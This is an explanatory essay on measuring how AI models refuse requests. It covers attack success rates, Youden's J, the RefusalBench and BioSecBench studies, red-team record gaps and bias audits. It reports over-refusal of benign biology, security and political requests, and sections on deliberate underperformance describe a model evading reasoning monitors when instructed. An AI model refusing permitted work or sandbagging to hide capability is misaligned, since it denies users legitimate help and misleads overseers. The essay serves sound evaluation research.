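Safeguard tests commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get harmful help from the model. Some report its complement, the share of attempts that fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the proportion of a fixed set of adversarial prompts that each model refused. Astra refused more than its predecessors, but part of that lead was to be expected, since OpenAI had used attacks designed to get past earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had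 not used in Astra's training, which makes them a better check.

The number of attempts also matters. In another test, OpenAI gave an attacker n attempts and counted the model as successful only if it never gave unsafe help. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters it uses in its products, so they measure the model and not the whole system.

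A program that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero however many attempts were made, but it would be useless. Evaluators therefore add harmless control prompts and measure over-refusal, the share of these that a model refuses. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures, handling more harmful requests safely while refusing fewer legitimate ones.

The control prompts should resemble the harmful ones, because unrelated prompts, such as questions about gardening, would not reveal that a model refuses anything alarming. *Defensive Refusal Bias* used 2,390 examples from a student competition in defending computer networks. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a defensive request that contained security-related keywords as one with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means making a computer harder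 to attack.

Refusals to dangerous prompts can't measure over-refusal. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, has an "over-refusal proxy" that counts safe responses containing refusal phrases. But the benchmark consists of risky questions, so a high value could mean that the model was right to refuse.

*UniSAFE* (2026), which tests models that handle both text and images, splits its safety score into refusals and harmless output. GPT-5 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals. A combined score wouldn't show whether a model declined a risky request or turned it into something harmless.

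### Youden's J

Youden's J combines the two kinds of prompt in one number:

J = refusal rate on prompts that a model should refuse − refusal rate on prompts that it should not refuse

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that refuses nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that refuses 40% of prompts at random also scores 0, because it refuses 40% of both kinds. A negative score means the model refuses harmless prompts more often than dangerous ones.

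The formula gives equal weight to the two rates, but harmless requests are far more common in ordinary use, and a single dangerous answer may do far more damage than a needless refusal. J measures how well a model tells the two kinds of prompt apart. Whether the model's balance of errors is acceptable depends on how common and how harmful each error is.

### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used J to compare 19 models on biological research prompts in May 2026. (An unrelated 2025 paper, also called *RefusalBench*, tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they are given are flawed.) The 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and the prompts in each set share the same task and differ only in the protein. The benign prompt uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline prompt uses a protein from a more dangerous organism, and the dual-use prompt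 uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Differences in refusals within a set are therefore unlikely to come from the type of task.

Each model received every prompt five times. Three judge models from companies with no model in the main comparison classified each response as full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or non-responsive. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 "should-refuse" prompts, which ask for harmful results with no legitimate research purpose. They expected any well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of these.

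The table shows seven of the 19 models. J compares the dual-use and benign rates.

| Model | All 141 prompts | Benign | Dual-use | J | Should-refuse prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 100% |
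| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing prompts it should refuse from those it should answer, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but its J, which measures this ability, was close to zero because it refused prompts about a human protein almost as often as prompts about a toxin. Llama 3.3 and two other models refused only one of 75 attempts on the prompts they should have refused.

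A higher refusal rate can also hide a decline in performance. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them were benign. Both models refused every dual-use prompt, so refusing more couldn't improve detection of those prompts, and J fell from 0.667 to 0.234.

Whether J ranks the models correctly depends on whether they should refuse the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues say these prompts retain a legitimate research context, which makes some refusals debatable. They therefore also calculate J using the should-refuse prompts instead. Grok 4.20 still leads, with 0.970, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from 0.132 to 0.922. Gemini refused clearly dangerous requests and seldom refused a research task because of the protein involved. The paper relies mainly on the dual-use version of J, but Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the study,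 uses the should-refuse version on its *RefusalBench* leaderboard and calls it the paper's headline metric.

The dual-use version also shows that equal weighting can conceal a trade-off. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous and that models refuse at the rates in the table. Grok 4.20 would answer about 18 dangerous requests and refuse 3,000 harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.5 would answer no dangerous requests and refuse about 32,900 harmless ones. J favours Grok 4.20, but someone who considers one dangerous answer worse than about 1,600 needless refusals should prefer Opus 4.5. There is no such trade-off on the should-refuse prompts, because both models refused every time.

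The results describe each model as its provider delivers it. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models (2,218 of 2,223) had the same reason code, safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues took as a sign that they came from a filter or a few standard refusals. They also tested five models on 36 of the prompts under four other sets of standing instructions. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three, mostly because one set told models to refuse when in doubt. The study did not test deliberate attacks, so a high J is not evidence that safeguards would withstand them.

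### Partial help

A yes-or-no refusal label also does not identify answers that are hedged but still helpful. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17.0% of dual-use requests, partly complied with 64.3% and fully complied with only 16.2%. DeepSeek R1 refused none, but 36.2% of its answers were partial.

Of the 18 models that Weidener and colleagues class as frontier, nine refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially answered at least 10% of them. About a third of the partial answers from these nine models had a safety-related reason code. The researchers did not assess how useful any of the answers would be to an attacker. A partial answer might be either a complete protocol with a warning or a pointer to a harmless alternative, and the data don't show which.

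*BioDisclose* (2026), another biomedical safety benchmark, deals with this by scoring what a response discloses. A reply that opens with a refusal and then gives technical details is scored on the details.

The RefusalBench paper is also inconsistent about which of its categories count as refusals. Its methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers, its results count direct and indirect refusals, and its supplement says that the main study counted all three. For GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts, the refusal rates under these definitions are 31%, 42% and 46% respectively, and the published table reports 42%.

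### BioSecBench-Refusal

RefusalBench prompts name the protein that makes a task risky, whereas *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) hides the risk in attached files. Its 46 "red-team" tasks look like normal research, but a model that analyses the data can find a hazard. Another 61 "routine" tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words such as "toxin". The researchers, some of them from LatchBio, tested 16 combinations of model and agent framework, with three runs per task.

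Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, so its J would be negative. The two rates were closely correlated across combinations (r = 0.91), which suggests that both depended on the wording of the requests. Most refusals were classifier blocks. For GPT-5.5, for example, a filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%.

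A negative J is less damning here than in RefusalBench, because the routine and red-team tasks are not matched. The designers deliberately used more alarming language in the routine tasks and kept obvious warning terms out of the red-team tasks. Wintermute and colleagues also say that routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so refusing one may reflect a strict policy rather than a mistake. Their results still show that filters that react to wording can block published science and miss a concealed hazard.

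The red-team tasks also make it hard to test capability and safeguards separately. A model can refuse a hidden hazard for the right reason only if it can find it, so a failure to refuse may show a lack of biological skill rather than a lack of caution. In a variation, the researchers asked models to judge whether each task was acceptable and give a reason. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, compared with 13% when asked to carry them out. The gain is small, and filters had blocked so many requests that few were left for the models to decide on.

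### Timeouts and provider errors

Recording a timed-out request as a safe response can make a model look safer than it is. The user gets nothing harmful, but a timeout is not a safeguard, and an attacker can send the request again. Suppose 100 attacks produce 20 harmful answers, 50 refusals and 30 timeouts. Counting the timeouts as safe gives an attack success rate of 20%, and excluding them gives 29% (20 of 70). If every timed-out request would have produced a harmful answer, the rate would be 50%.

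Timeouts may also be more common among harmful answers. A refusal is usually one sentence, while a detailed protocol takes much longer to write and is more likely to exceed a time limit. The lost results would then be missing not at random, and the model would look safer than it is. Evaluators can address this by rerunning failed requests and reporting any that still have no result as a separate category.

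A classifier block is different, because the safeguard worked as its developer intended. In its main analysis, which describes the whole system, *BioDisclose* gives blocked requests the safest score. The paper also reports how often blocks occur and repeats the analysis without them.

Studies are less consistent about empty or broken responses. *Who Judges the Judges?* counts three empty responses as safe refusals. Three responses can hardly change a result, but the same rule could change the result for a model that often returns nothing. By contrast, Wintermute and colleagues counted runs with no usable output (509 of 5,136) as not blocked. This can make refusal rates too low, but it avoids counting crashes as safe refusals.

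Weidener and colleagues dropped six timeouts from a planned 13,395 responses and describe them as non-systematic. All six involved two of the 141 prompts, so they were probably not random, but they are too few to matter. A larger problem arose in their test of different instructions, where one judge model labelled 1,335 of 2,298 responses as non-responsive. The researchers found that many of these were long technical answers, so they left the non-responsive category out of the refusal rate for that test. Including it would have counted actual help as refusals.

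### Refusal or deliberate underperformance

Another problem for capability tests is that a model can perform badly without openly refusing. It may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, which can produce the same wrong answer as ignorance. Some safety training can also have this effect. OpenAI trains its models to give limited, safe answers to certain dual-use requests, and a grader might mark these as failed attempts. The rule in *ABC-Bench* would catch such an answer only if the model mentioned safety.

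A very low score on a multiple-choice test can reveal sandbagging. A model that guesses at random should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right. A score of 10 would be extremely unlikely by chance and would suggest that the model identified many of the correct answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from psychologists who test whether patients are faking an impairment. But the method did not catch small models told to underperform, because they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test for detecting sandbagging from a sequence of scores, but the test relies on a simplified model of how an agent would behave.

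Evaluators can also check transcripts for signs that a model is holding back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such check, in which another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. The transcripts came from the final model, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. This method can catch a model that writes about holding back, but not one that hides it.

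OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without detection when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring of its written reasoning. A transcript with no sign of underperformance is therefore weak evidence of full effort, although the finding is not evidence that Astra hides underperformance unprompted.

Testing a helpful-only version of a model is only a partial check for hidden capabilities. If it scores much higher than the released model, refusal training or filters have probably hidden a capability, but the gap doesn't show whether the released model was deliberately underperforming. If both versions score low, either both lack the skill or both are deliberately underperforming. When a model neither refuses openly nor scores below chance, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

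## What red-team records leave out

An automated safeguard test sends a fixed list of prompts, so its designers know how many attempts it made. In a human red-team exercise, testers choose what to attack, how hard to try and when to stop. A low success rate may mean that the model resisted their attacks, or that they gave up early or avoided the topics where the model was weakest.

### From the first attempt to the final label

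An early Anthropic dataset shows where the gaps arise. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how 324 online workers made 38,961 attacks on the company's chatbots, which are now long obsolete. Each worker picked a topic, wrote a short plan and talked to a chatbot, then rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Reviewers later rated a sample of the transcripts.

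The first gaps come from testers' choice of targets, because an attack that nobody tries leaves no record, not even an empty field. The instructions encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. This protects them, but it also means that a topic such as child abuse or self-harm may be rare in the data because workers avoided it, not because the models were safe on it. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included some code. Anthropic's staff also knew that asking the chatbot to play a malevolent character was a successful attack, but no worker had tried it.

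Red-team records can also undercount attempts. Workers saw two possible replies to each message and chose the more harmful one. This gave them two chances per message, so their success rate is higher than an ordinary user's would be. In other exercises, testers may try prompts on a private account first and log only the promising ones.

Testers then decide when to stop. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers for four turns but did not enforce this, and most conversations lasted between one and four. In a one-turn conversation, the attack could have succeeded immediately, or the worker could have given up after a refusal. The worker's rating helps tell these apart, but the dataset has no field for why the conversation ended. Most workers were paid per set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour by moving on from a difficult target. Some reused a template that asked for an insult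 beginning with a particular letter.

By their own ratings, workers succeeded about 35% of the time. The scale had no "unsure" option, so a worker who could not tell whether bomb-making instructions would work still had to choose a number. Ganguli and colleagues suggest letting workers flag attacks that only an expert can judge.

Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 transcripts, and agreement about what counts as a successful attack was modest at best. The paper measures agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the full scale with the original worker's rating included. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as successes and the rest as failures, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker's rating.

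Reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it. If they skipped the most graphic ones, the attacks most likely to have succeeded were also the most likely to lack a rating. Giving skipped transcripts to someone else would supply the missing ratings, but they would come from people less easily disturbed. A count of skips for each transcript would help readers judge how much skipping affected the ratings.

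Before publication, Anthropic also removed transcripts that matched a filter for personal information, such as addresses and social security numbers. One cluster of 916 attacks in the dataset sought such information. An attack that obtained an address was more likely to trigger the filter than one that met a refusal, so the transcripts are missing not at random, and the public file probably understates how often these attacks worked. The paper gives 38,961 as both the number of attacks collected and the number released, so the number removed is unclear. The accompanying datasheet states that no information is missing from individual records, but this doesn't cover transcripts that were removed entirely.

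### How the denominator changes the success rate

Even a complete log can yield several success rates. Suppose 20 testers hold 100 sessions with a model and send 600 messages. In 24 sessions, the model gives one harmful reply. Another 36 run to the time limit without one, and testers abandon the remaining 40 after a refusal. Twelve of the testers get at least one harmful reply. The success rate is then 4% of messages, 24% of all sessions, 40% of sessions that weren't abandoned, or 60% of testers.

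| Denominator | Success rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 24 of 600, or 4% | How often a message got a harmful reply |
| Sessions | 24 of 100, or 24% | How often a session produced one |
| Sessions not abandoned | 24 of 60, or 40% | How often a session produced one, if the tester did not give up |
| Testers | 12 of 20, or 60% | How many testers got one at some point |

Testers presumably gave up on the sessions that were going badly, so the 40% does not measure what would have happened if every tester had persisted.

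Dropping abandoned sessions can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model refuses more firmly, so that testers abandon 70 of 100 sessions. Of the other 30, 18 produce a harmful reply. Attacks on the second model succeed less often than attacks on the first across all sessions (18% versus 24%), but more often in the sessions that testers did not abandon (60% versus 40%). Dropping the abandoned sessions therefore makes the second model look less safe because it discouraged more attackers.

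The rate per tester rises with the number of sessions each person holds, since each session is another chance to succeed. The rate per session gives more weight to prolific testers. In Anthropic's dataset, about 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the 35% success rate mostly reflects their results. But the main comparisons between models held when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for each worker's skill.

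The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used a measure that leaves out failed attacks. Its *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, slides for testers in a pilot programme, lists the number of turns needed to complete a successful attack, along with the number of vulnerabilities found and the success rate of attempts. Suppose testers hold ten sessions with each of two models. The first model produces harmful output on the fifth turn every time. The second does so on the first turn in two sessions, and testers abandon the other eight after ten turns. The average successful attack takes five turns against the first model and one against the second, so the second looks easier to break by this measure.

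A better measure is the total number of turns divided by the number of successes, which is 5 for the first model and 41 for the second. Statisticians call the abandoned sessions censored, because we know only that a success would have taken more than ten turns. The figure of 41 assumes that every turn has the same chance of success and that testers do not quit because their prospects are poor. If they do, 41 is probably too low.

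### Doubtful cases in NIST's ARIA pilot

The slides come from Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues evaluated seven applications from five organisations. Testers tried to make chatbots reveal television spoilers, suggest meals that broke a user's dietary rules, or invent travel information. Spoilers stood in for dangerous or private information. Using spoilers avoids some of the gaps in Anthropic's data, since few reviewers would skip a transcript about a television plot. However, a chatbot that withholds spoilers may not withhold a weapon design as reliably.

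The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) called for testers to submit their attacks and for trained assessors to decide which had succeeded. NIST (2025) reports results for 508 annotated dialogues, including ordinary use, scripted tests and red teaming. Four annotators gave 964 labels on whether an application had violated a guardrail, its rule about what to share and withhold.

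| Guardrail violated? | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 19% |
| No | 445 | 46% |
| Unable to determine | 111 | 12% |
| No determination | 223 | 23% |

More than a third of the labels contain no verdict. The violation rate is 29% if an analyst drops those labels, 19% if the analyst counts them all as "no", and 54% if the analyst counts them all as "yes".

That range is probably too wide, because "no determination" covers both annotators who answered "no" to an earlier question and those who answered "unable to determine". Neither group gave a verdict on this question, but for those who answered "no", the question about a violation may not have applied. If it applied to none of the 223, the rate lies between 25% and 40%. Separate codes for the two earlier answers would show how much of the range reflects real uncertainty.

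NIST also gives 267 "calibrated" labels, without the doubtful categories. Of these, 49 are "yes" and 218 are "no", a violation rate of 18%. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* describes a process of training, feedback, calibration and a second review, which could have settled many doubtful cases. But at least 241 of the 508 dialogues (508 − 267) have no calibrated label, and the tables do not show how many of those were doubtful. If most were, the 18% rate mainly describes the clearer cases.

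A "yes" can mean either that a tester extracted something forbidden or that the chatbot withheld permitted content, because NIST counts both as violations. Its instructions invited testers to make the chatbot hold back harmless information. A chatbot that refused every question about a series would reveal no spoilers but still violate the guardrail. Counting both is a reasonable way to discourage over-refusal, but an analyst who wants to know how often chatbots leaked forbidden content would need separate codes for leaks and needless refusals.

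The pilot did include a set of questions, called dialogue dynamics, where annotators could record how a conversation ended. They filled it in only 62 times, so at most 12% of the dialogues have an answer. One of its items has a red-team score for only one of the three example applications, and the published averages match a calculation that leaves the item out for the other two. Recalculating without the item for all three would raise that one application's annotator-based red-team score from 3.75 to 3.95 out of 10, where higher means more risk. This does not affect a ranking, since NIST warns against comparing the applications.

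Testers in the pilot also reported in a questionnaire how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. This is an easy way to get a denominator for the success rate, although it relies on memory. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) collected views from 51 red-teamers and 19 people who used the applications normally, and combined these views with the annotators' labels in a risk score.

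The questionnaire did not always let testers record that they were unsure or that a question did not apply. Testers had to say whether it was obvious when a violation occurred, and anyone unsure was told to answer "Rarely". That answer otherwise means less than 25% of the time, so testers who had no idea cannot be told apart from those who were confident that violations were hard to spot. Another question asked how much effort it took to produce a violation, from very low to very high, and had no suitable answer for testers who never produced one.

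### What an "unsure" label can mean

The best data on "unsure" labels come from a Google project on how people judge chatbot safety, described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. They answered a series of safety questions about each conversation with "yes" (unsafe), "no" or "unsure". After removing 19 people for poor-quality work, the researchers had 36,400 overall ratings, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

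The 6% understates how often people were unsure. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe", and the rating was "unsure" only if a person gave at least one "unsure" and no "yes". Someone who answered "yes" to one question and "unsure" to five others was counted as "unsafe".

About 6% of ratings are "unsure", so how an analyst treats them has little effect on the overall rate. The share of unsafe ratings is 33% if "unsure" counts as safe, 35% if the analyst drops it, and 39% if it counts as unsafe. The choice can matter more for a single conversation. If 49 people call a conversation safe, 46 call it unsafe and 9 are unsure, dropping the nine makes the majority label "safe", while counting them as unsafe makes it "unsafe".

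An "unsure" label may mean that the conversation is borderline or the safety policy is vague, or that the rater is tired, does not know the topic or dislikes committing to an answer. In Aroyo and colleagues' data, every rater rated every conversation, so an analyst can investigate which explanation fits. If the "unsure" ratings cluster on a few conversations, those conversations are probably ambiguous, but if they come mostly from a few raters, the cause is more likely to be the raters. Aroyo and colleagues also asked raters whether each conversation was on a familiar topic, which helps to separate ignorance from real ambiguity. Many red-team exercises have only one rater per conversation, so an analyst cannot make these comparisons, and "unsure" is mainly a reason to get a second opinion.

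The ratings also depend on which raters the researchers ask and which they remove. Safety experts disagreed with the majority of the other raters on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Counting "unsure" as either answer would change the ratings much less than replacing one group of raters with the other.

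Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. These are sensible signs of carelessness, but the rule removed 14 of 61 men and only 5 of 62 women (calculated from the figures before and after removal). If men and women judge safety differently, this changes the average. The released dataset includes and marks the removed raters, so other researchers can check the effect.

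### When testers give up

Keeping "abandoned" as a category gives a rough measure of how much effort an attack takes. If testers leave half of all sessions after the first refusal, a refusal may be enough to stop many casual attackers, which a plain success rate would not show. But testers also leave because they get bored, run out of time or lose their connection. A provider may also suspend an account mid-session because the attacks were starting to work. These endings need separate codes, since a suspension is almost no evidence of the tester's patience.

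Comparing abandonment rates between models is safest when the organisers assign testers to models at random. Ganguli and colleagues did this, and did not tell workers which model they had. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the models rather than the testers, but it does not show whether the abandoned attacks would have failed.

An organiser can estimate how many abandoned sessions would have succeeded by asking other testers to continue a random sample of them. In the earlier example with 40 abandoned sessions, suppose new testers continue 20 for up to ten more turns and succeed in five. About ten of the 40 would then have succeeded with that much extra effort, and the estimated success rate across all 100 sessions is 34%.

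### Bounties, flaw reports and the fear of reporting

Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, usually receive reports only of successful attempts. Few people write to a company to say that they tried 200 prompts and found no flaws. Unpaid voluntary reports have the same limitation. Suppose a company receives 30 valid reports about each of two models. If testers sent 300 messages to one model and 30,000 to the other, the success rates are 10% and 0.1%, but the company can't tell this from the reports alone.

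If a bug bounty programme pays only for the first report of each flaw, its records don't show how many people found it. A flaw that 500 testers found in an afternoon appears once, as does one that a single expert found after a month. The number of reports also rises with the reward and the publicity. A company that doubles its payments may receive more reports even if its model has become safer.

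If a company can reproduce one reported bypass of a safeguard, the claim that nobody can bypass it is false. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, since it may mean that few people tried. The company could learn more by giving participants registered accounts and counting all their messages, including the unsuccessful ones. It would then have a success rate for those participants, though not for attackers in general.

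Some testers find flaws and don't report them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit independent research into most sensitive flaws. The terms deter malicious users, but they also restrict people who test models in good faith and fear losing their accounts or being sued. The paper draws on the researchers' own experience, which is good evidence that this fear exists but doesn't show how many reports it has prevented.

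These missing reports are unlikely to be a random selection. A tester risks much more by reporting how a chatbot helped with a weapon than by reporting that it recommended a closed restaurant, so the most serious findings may be the least likely to be recorded. Companies also have reasons to withhold findings. Ganguli and colleagues released their own dataset, but they list bad publicity and the exposure of weaknesses in live systems among the arguments against doing so.

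Longpre proposes a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for good-faith researchers who follow rules agreed in advance. Companies would also have to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, so that fear of losing access doesn't deter them. A company that adopted both measures should expect more reports, and more serious ones, even if its models stayed the same. Comparing the number of reported flaws before and after would then make the company look less safe because it had encouraged people to report them.

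## Bias audits that discard refusals

A bias audit checks whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. Auditors often give the model prompts that differ only in the group they mention, then score the replies for insults, stereotypes or hostility. Some remove refusals first, because "I can't assist with that request" expresses no view of anyone. But a model can also treat a group worse by declining to help its members.

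Suppose two groups each send an assistant 100 requests for a letter to a landlord. The assistant refuses 10 requests from the first group and 50 from the second, and the 140 letters it writes are equally good. An audit of the letters finds no difference between the groups, although the first received 90 letters and the second only 50.

### What a refusal filter removed

*Refusal Is Not Scored*, a study from the University of Cambridge, measured this loss on real responses. Its prompts describe people who are American or North Korean and have a mental health condition, either active or in remission. One set of prompts asks how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person, and the other asks what action to take on matters such as housing assistance. Three small models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) each gave 60 responses per nationality to each set, for a total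 of 360 per set.

Only Llama 3.1 refused, and it did so more often when the person was North Korean.

| Prompts | North Korean | American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would you feel? | 43 of 60 (72%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 2.15 |
| What action should you take? | 58 of 60 (97%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 1.76 |

The 95% intervals for the ratios are 1.52 to 3.31 and 1.51 to 2.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A standard filter would have discarded all 154 refusals before scoring.

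The apostrophe problem mentioned earlier nearly hid the disparity in the second ratio. The filter at first missed 20 of Llama's refusals, all in reply to North Korean prompts, because they had curly apostrophes. It found only 38 North Korean refusals and 33 American ones, a ratio of 1.15, and passed the other 20 on for scoring as if they were answers. An auditor who reported 1.15 would have described nearly equal treatment, even though the model answered only two of the 60 prompts about North Koreans.

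### Why restoring the refusals did not help

To test whether the gap appears when auditors stop filtering out refusals, the researchers scored all 154 refusals with seven instruments. Two are dictionaries of loaded or hurtful words (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), one is a classifier trained on toxic comments (toxic-bert), and four are language-model judges. The table shows the North Korean score divided by the American score, so a ratio above 1 means more measured bias in responses about North Koreans.

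| Instrument | Feelings, answers only | Feelings, with refusals | Actions, answers only | Actions, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | No flags | No flags |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

The other three instruments could not separate the groups. The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of every kind, and toxic-bert flagged none of the refusals.

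Bias-Lexicon and the Llama and Mistral judges measured less bias against North Koreans once the refusals were restored, mainly because they counted nearly all refusals as unbiased. The feelings set has 180 responses per nationality, of which 137 North Korean and 160 American ones are answers. If an instrument flags no refusals, restoring them leaves its counts of biased responses unchanged but raises the denominators from 137 and 160 to 180. The North Korean rate then falls by 24% and the American rate by 11%, so the ratio of the two falls by 14% whatever the answers contain. The Llama judge's ratio fell by 15%. With such an instrument, the more often a model refuses a group, the better it seems to treat that group.

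In the actions set, this turned a Bias-Lexicon result close to parity into one that suggests bias against Americans. The Mistral judge's ratios are the least certain, and its ratio of 4.96 has an interval of 2.35 to 16.17. The ratios are consistent with 34 flagged answers about North Koreans and only eight about Americans. One flagged refusal of an American prompt would explain the rest of the fall to 3.78 (by arithmetic).

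HurtLex appeared to succeed, with a ratio that rose above 1 in both sets, because it counted the "can" in "I can't" as a hurtful word. The program splits "I can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex lists "can", so every refusal matched. The score also depends on length, so one match in a seven-word refusal counts for far more than one match in a long answer. When the researchers deleted "can" from the dictionary, the ratios with refusals dropped to 0.77 and 0.97.

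The Llama judge sometimes identified refusal as a harm. It flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in ten of those cases its explanation described the refusal as unequal service. However, it applied the same reasoning to refusals of American prompts. A judge that reads one response at a time cannot detect which group gets more refusals, however accurate it is.

### How far the finding extends

Because all the refusals came from one model, the study can't show how common such gaps are. The three models are small by current standards, at 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the researchers ran them in compressed form. They chose prompts likely to provoke bias, so the refusal rates don't describe ordinary use. Refusals of prompts about North Korea may also reflect caution about sanctions rather than prejudice against North Koreans. These limits don't weaken the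 narrower claim that a filter can hide a large difference in treatment, because one example is enough to show that it can.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found unequal refusal in other models. Refusal rates were highest for Jews and Muslims in every model tested, while Christians and atheists were among the three religious groups with the lowest. Rates were also consistently low for Americans, Canadians and the French, and high for Mexicans. A high refusal rate can harm a group when the requests are harmless, such as a Muslim tenant asking for help, but it can protect the group when the requests are for insults about it. An audit therefore needs to report harmful and harmless requests separately.

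Refusals can also vary by language. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, reports them separately from answer quality. GPT-4o refused none of 400 open-ended questions in English, six in Swahili, eight in Zulu and two in the other six languages combined. Three newer models refused almost nothing in any language. *HealMed* cautions that such differences may reflect a provider's policies as well as the model's behaviour.

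Refusals were a minor part of the language gap in HealMed. Across the ten models whose open-ended answers it graded, the share of answers scoring below 3 out of 5 was 10.3% in English and 59.7% in Zulu. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed this difference, although one that scored only content would miss refusals like Llama 3.1's.

In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) audited six models that interpret images and counted refusal as a possible finding. They asked each model the same questions about the same pictures, ten times each, and grouped the replies by meaning. A model gets a high suspicion score when its replies are nearly uniform and differ from those of the other models. Phi-3.5-Vision stood out for refusing 64.7% of questions about pictures of Asian people. This finding compares Phi with other models, though, and showing unequal treatment would require comparing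 how Phi treats Asian people with how it treats other groups. The method would also overlook refusals of questions about a group if all six models refused them equally often, because no model would differ from the rest.

### Refusing to criticise governments

The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, treated refusal as the main outcome in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), its test of how models handle political criticism. In March 2026, the Board sent ten commercial models seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

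| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| A critical flyer or poem | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Satire or arguments involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Scoring only the finished flyers and poems would have missed the difference in the first row. Refusal rates also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests for critical material about permissive jurisdictions and 59% about restrictive ones, while GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%, respectively. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

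The Oversight Board defined refusal broadly, counting a satirical poem with no criticism in it and an essay covering both sides of a yes-or-no question. The 34% therefore measures how often models failed to do what the user asked, including cases where they never openly declined. The Board counted technical failures separately (476 of 14,000 requests) and switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters, so its results mostly reflect the models themselves.

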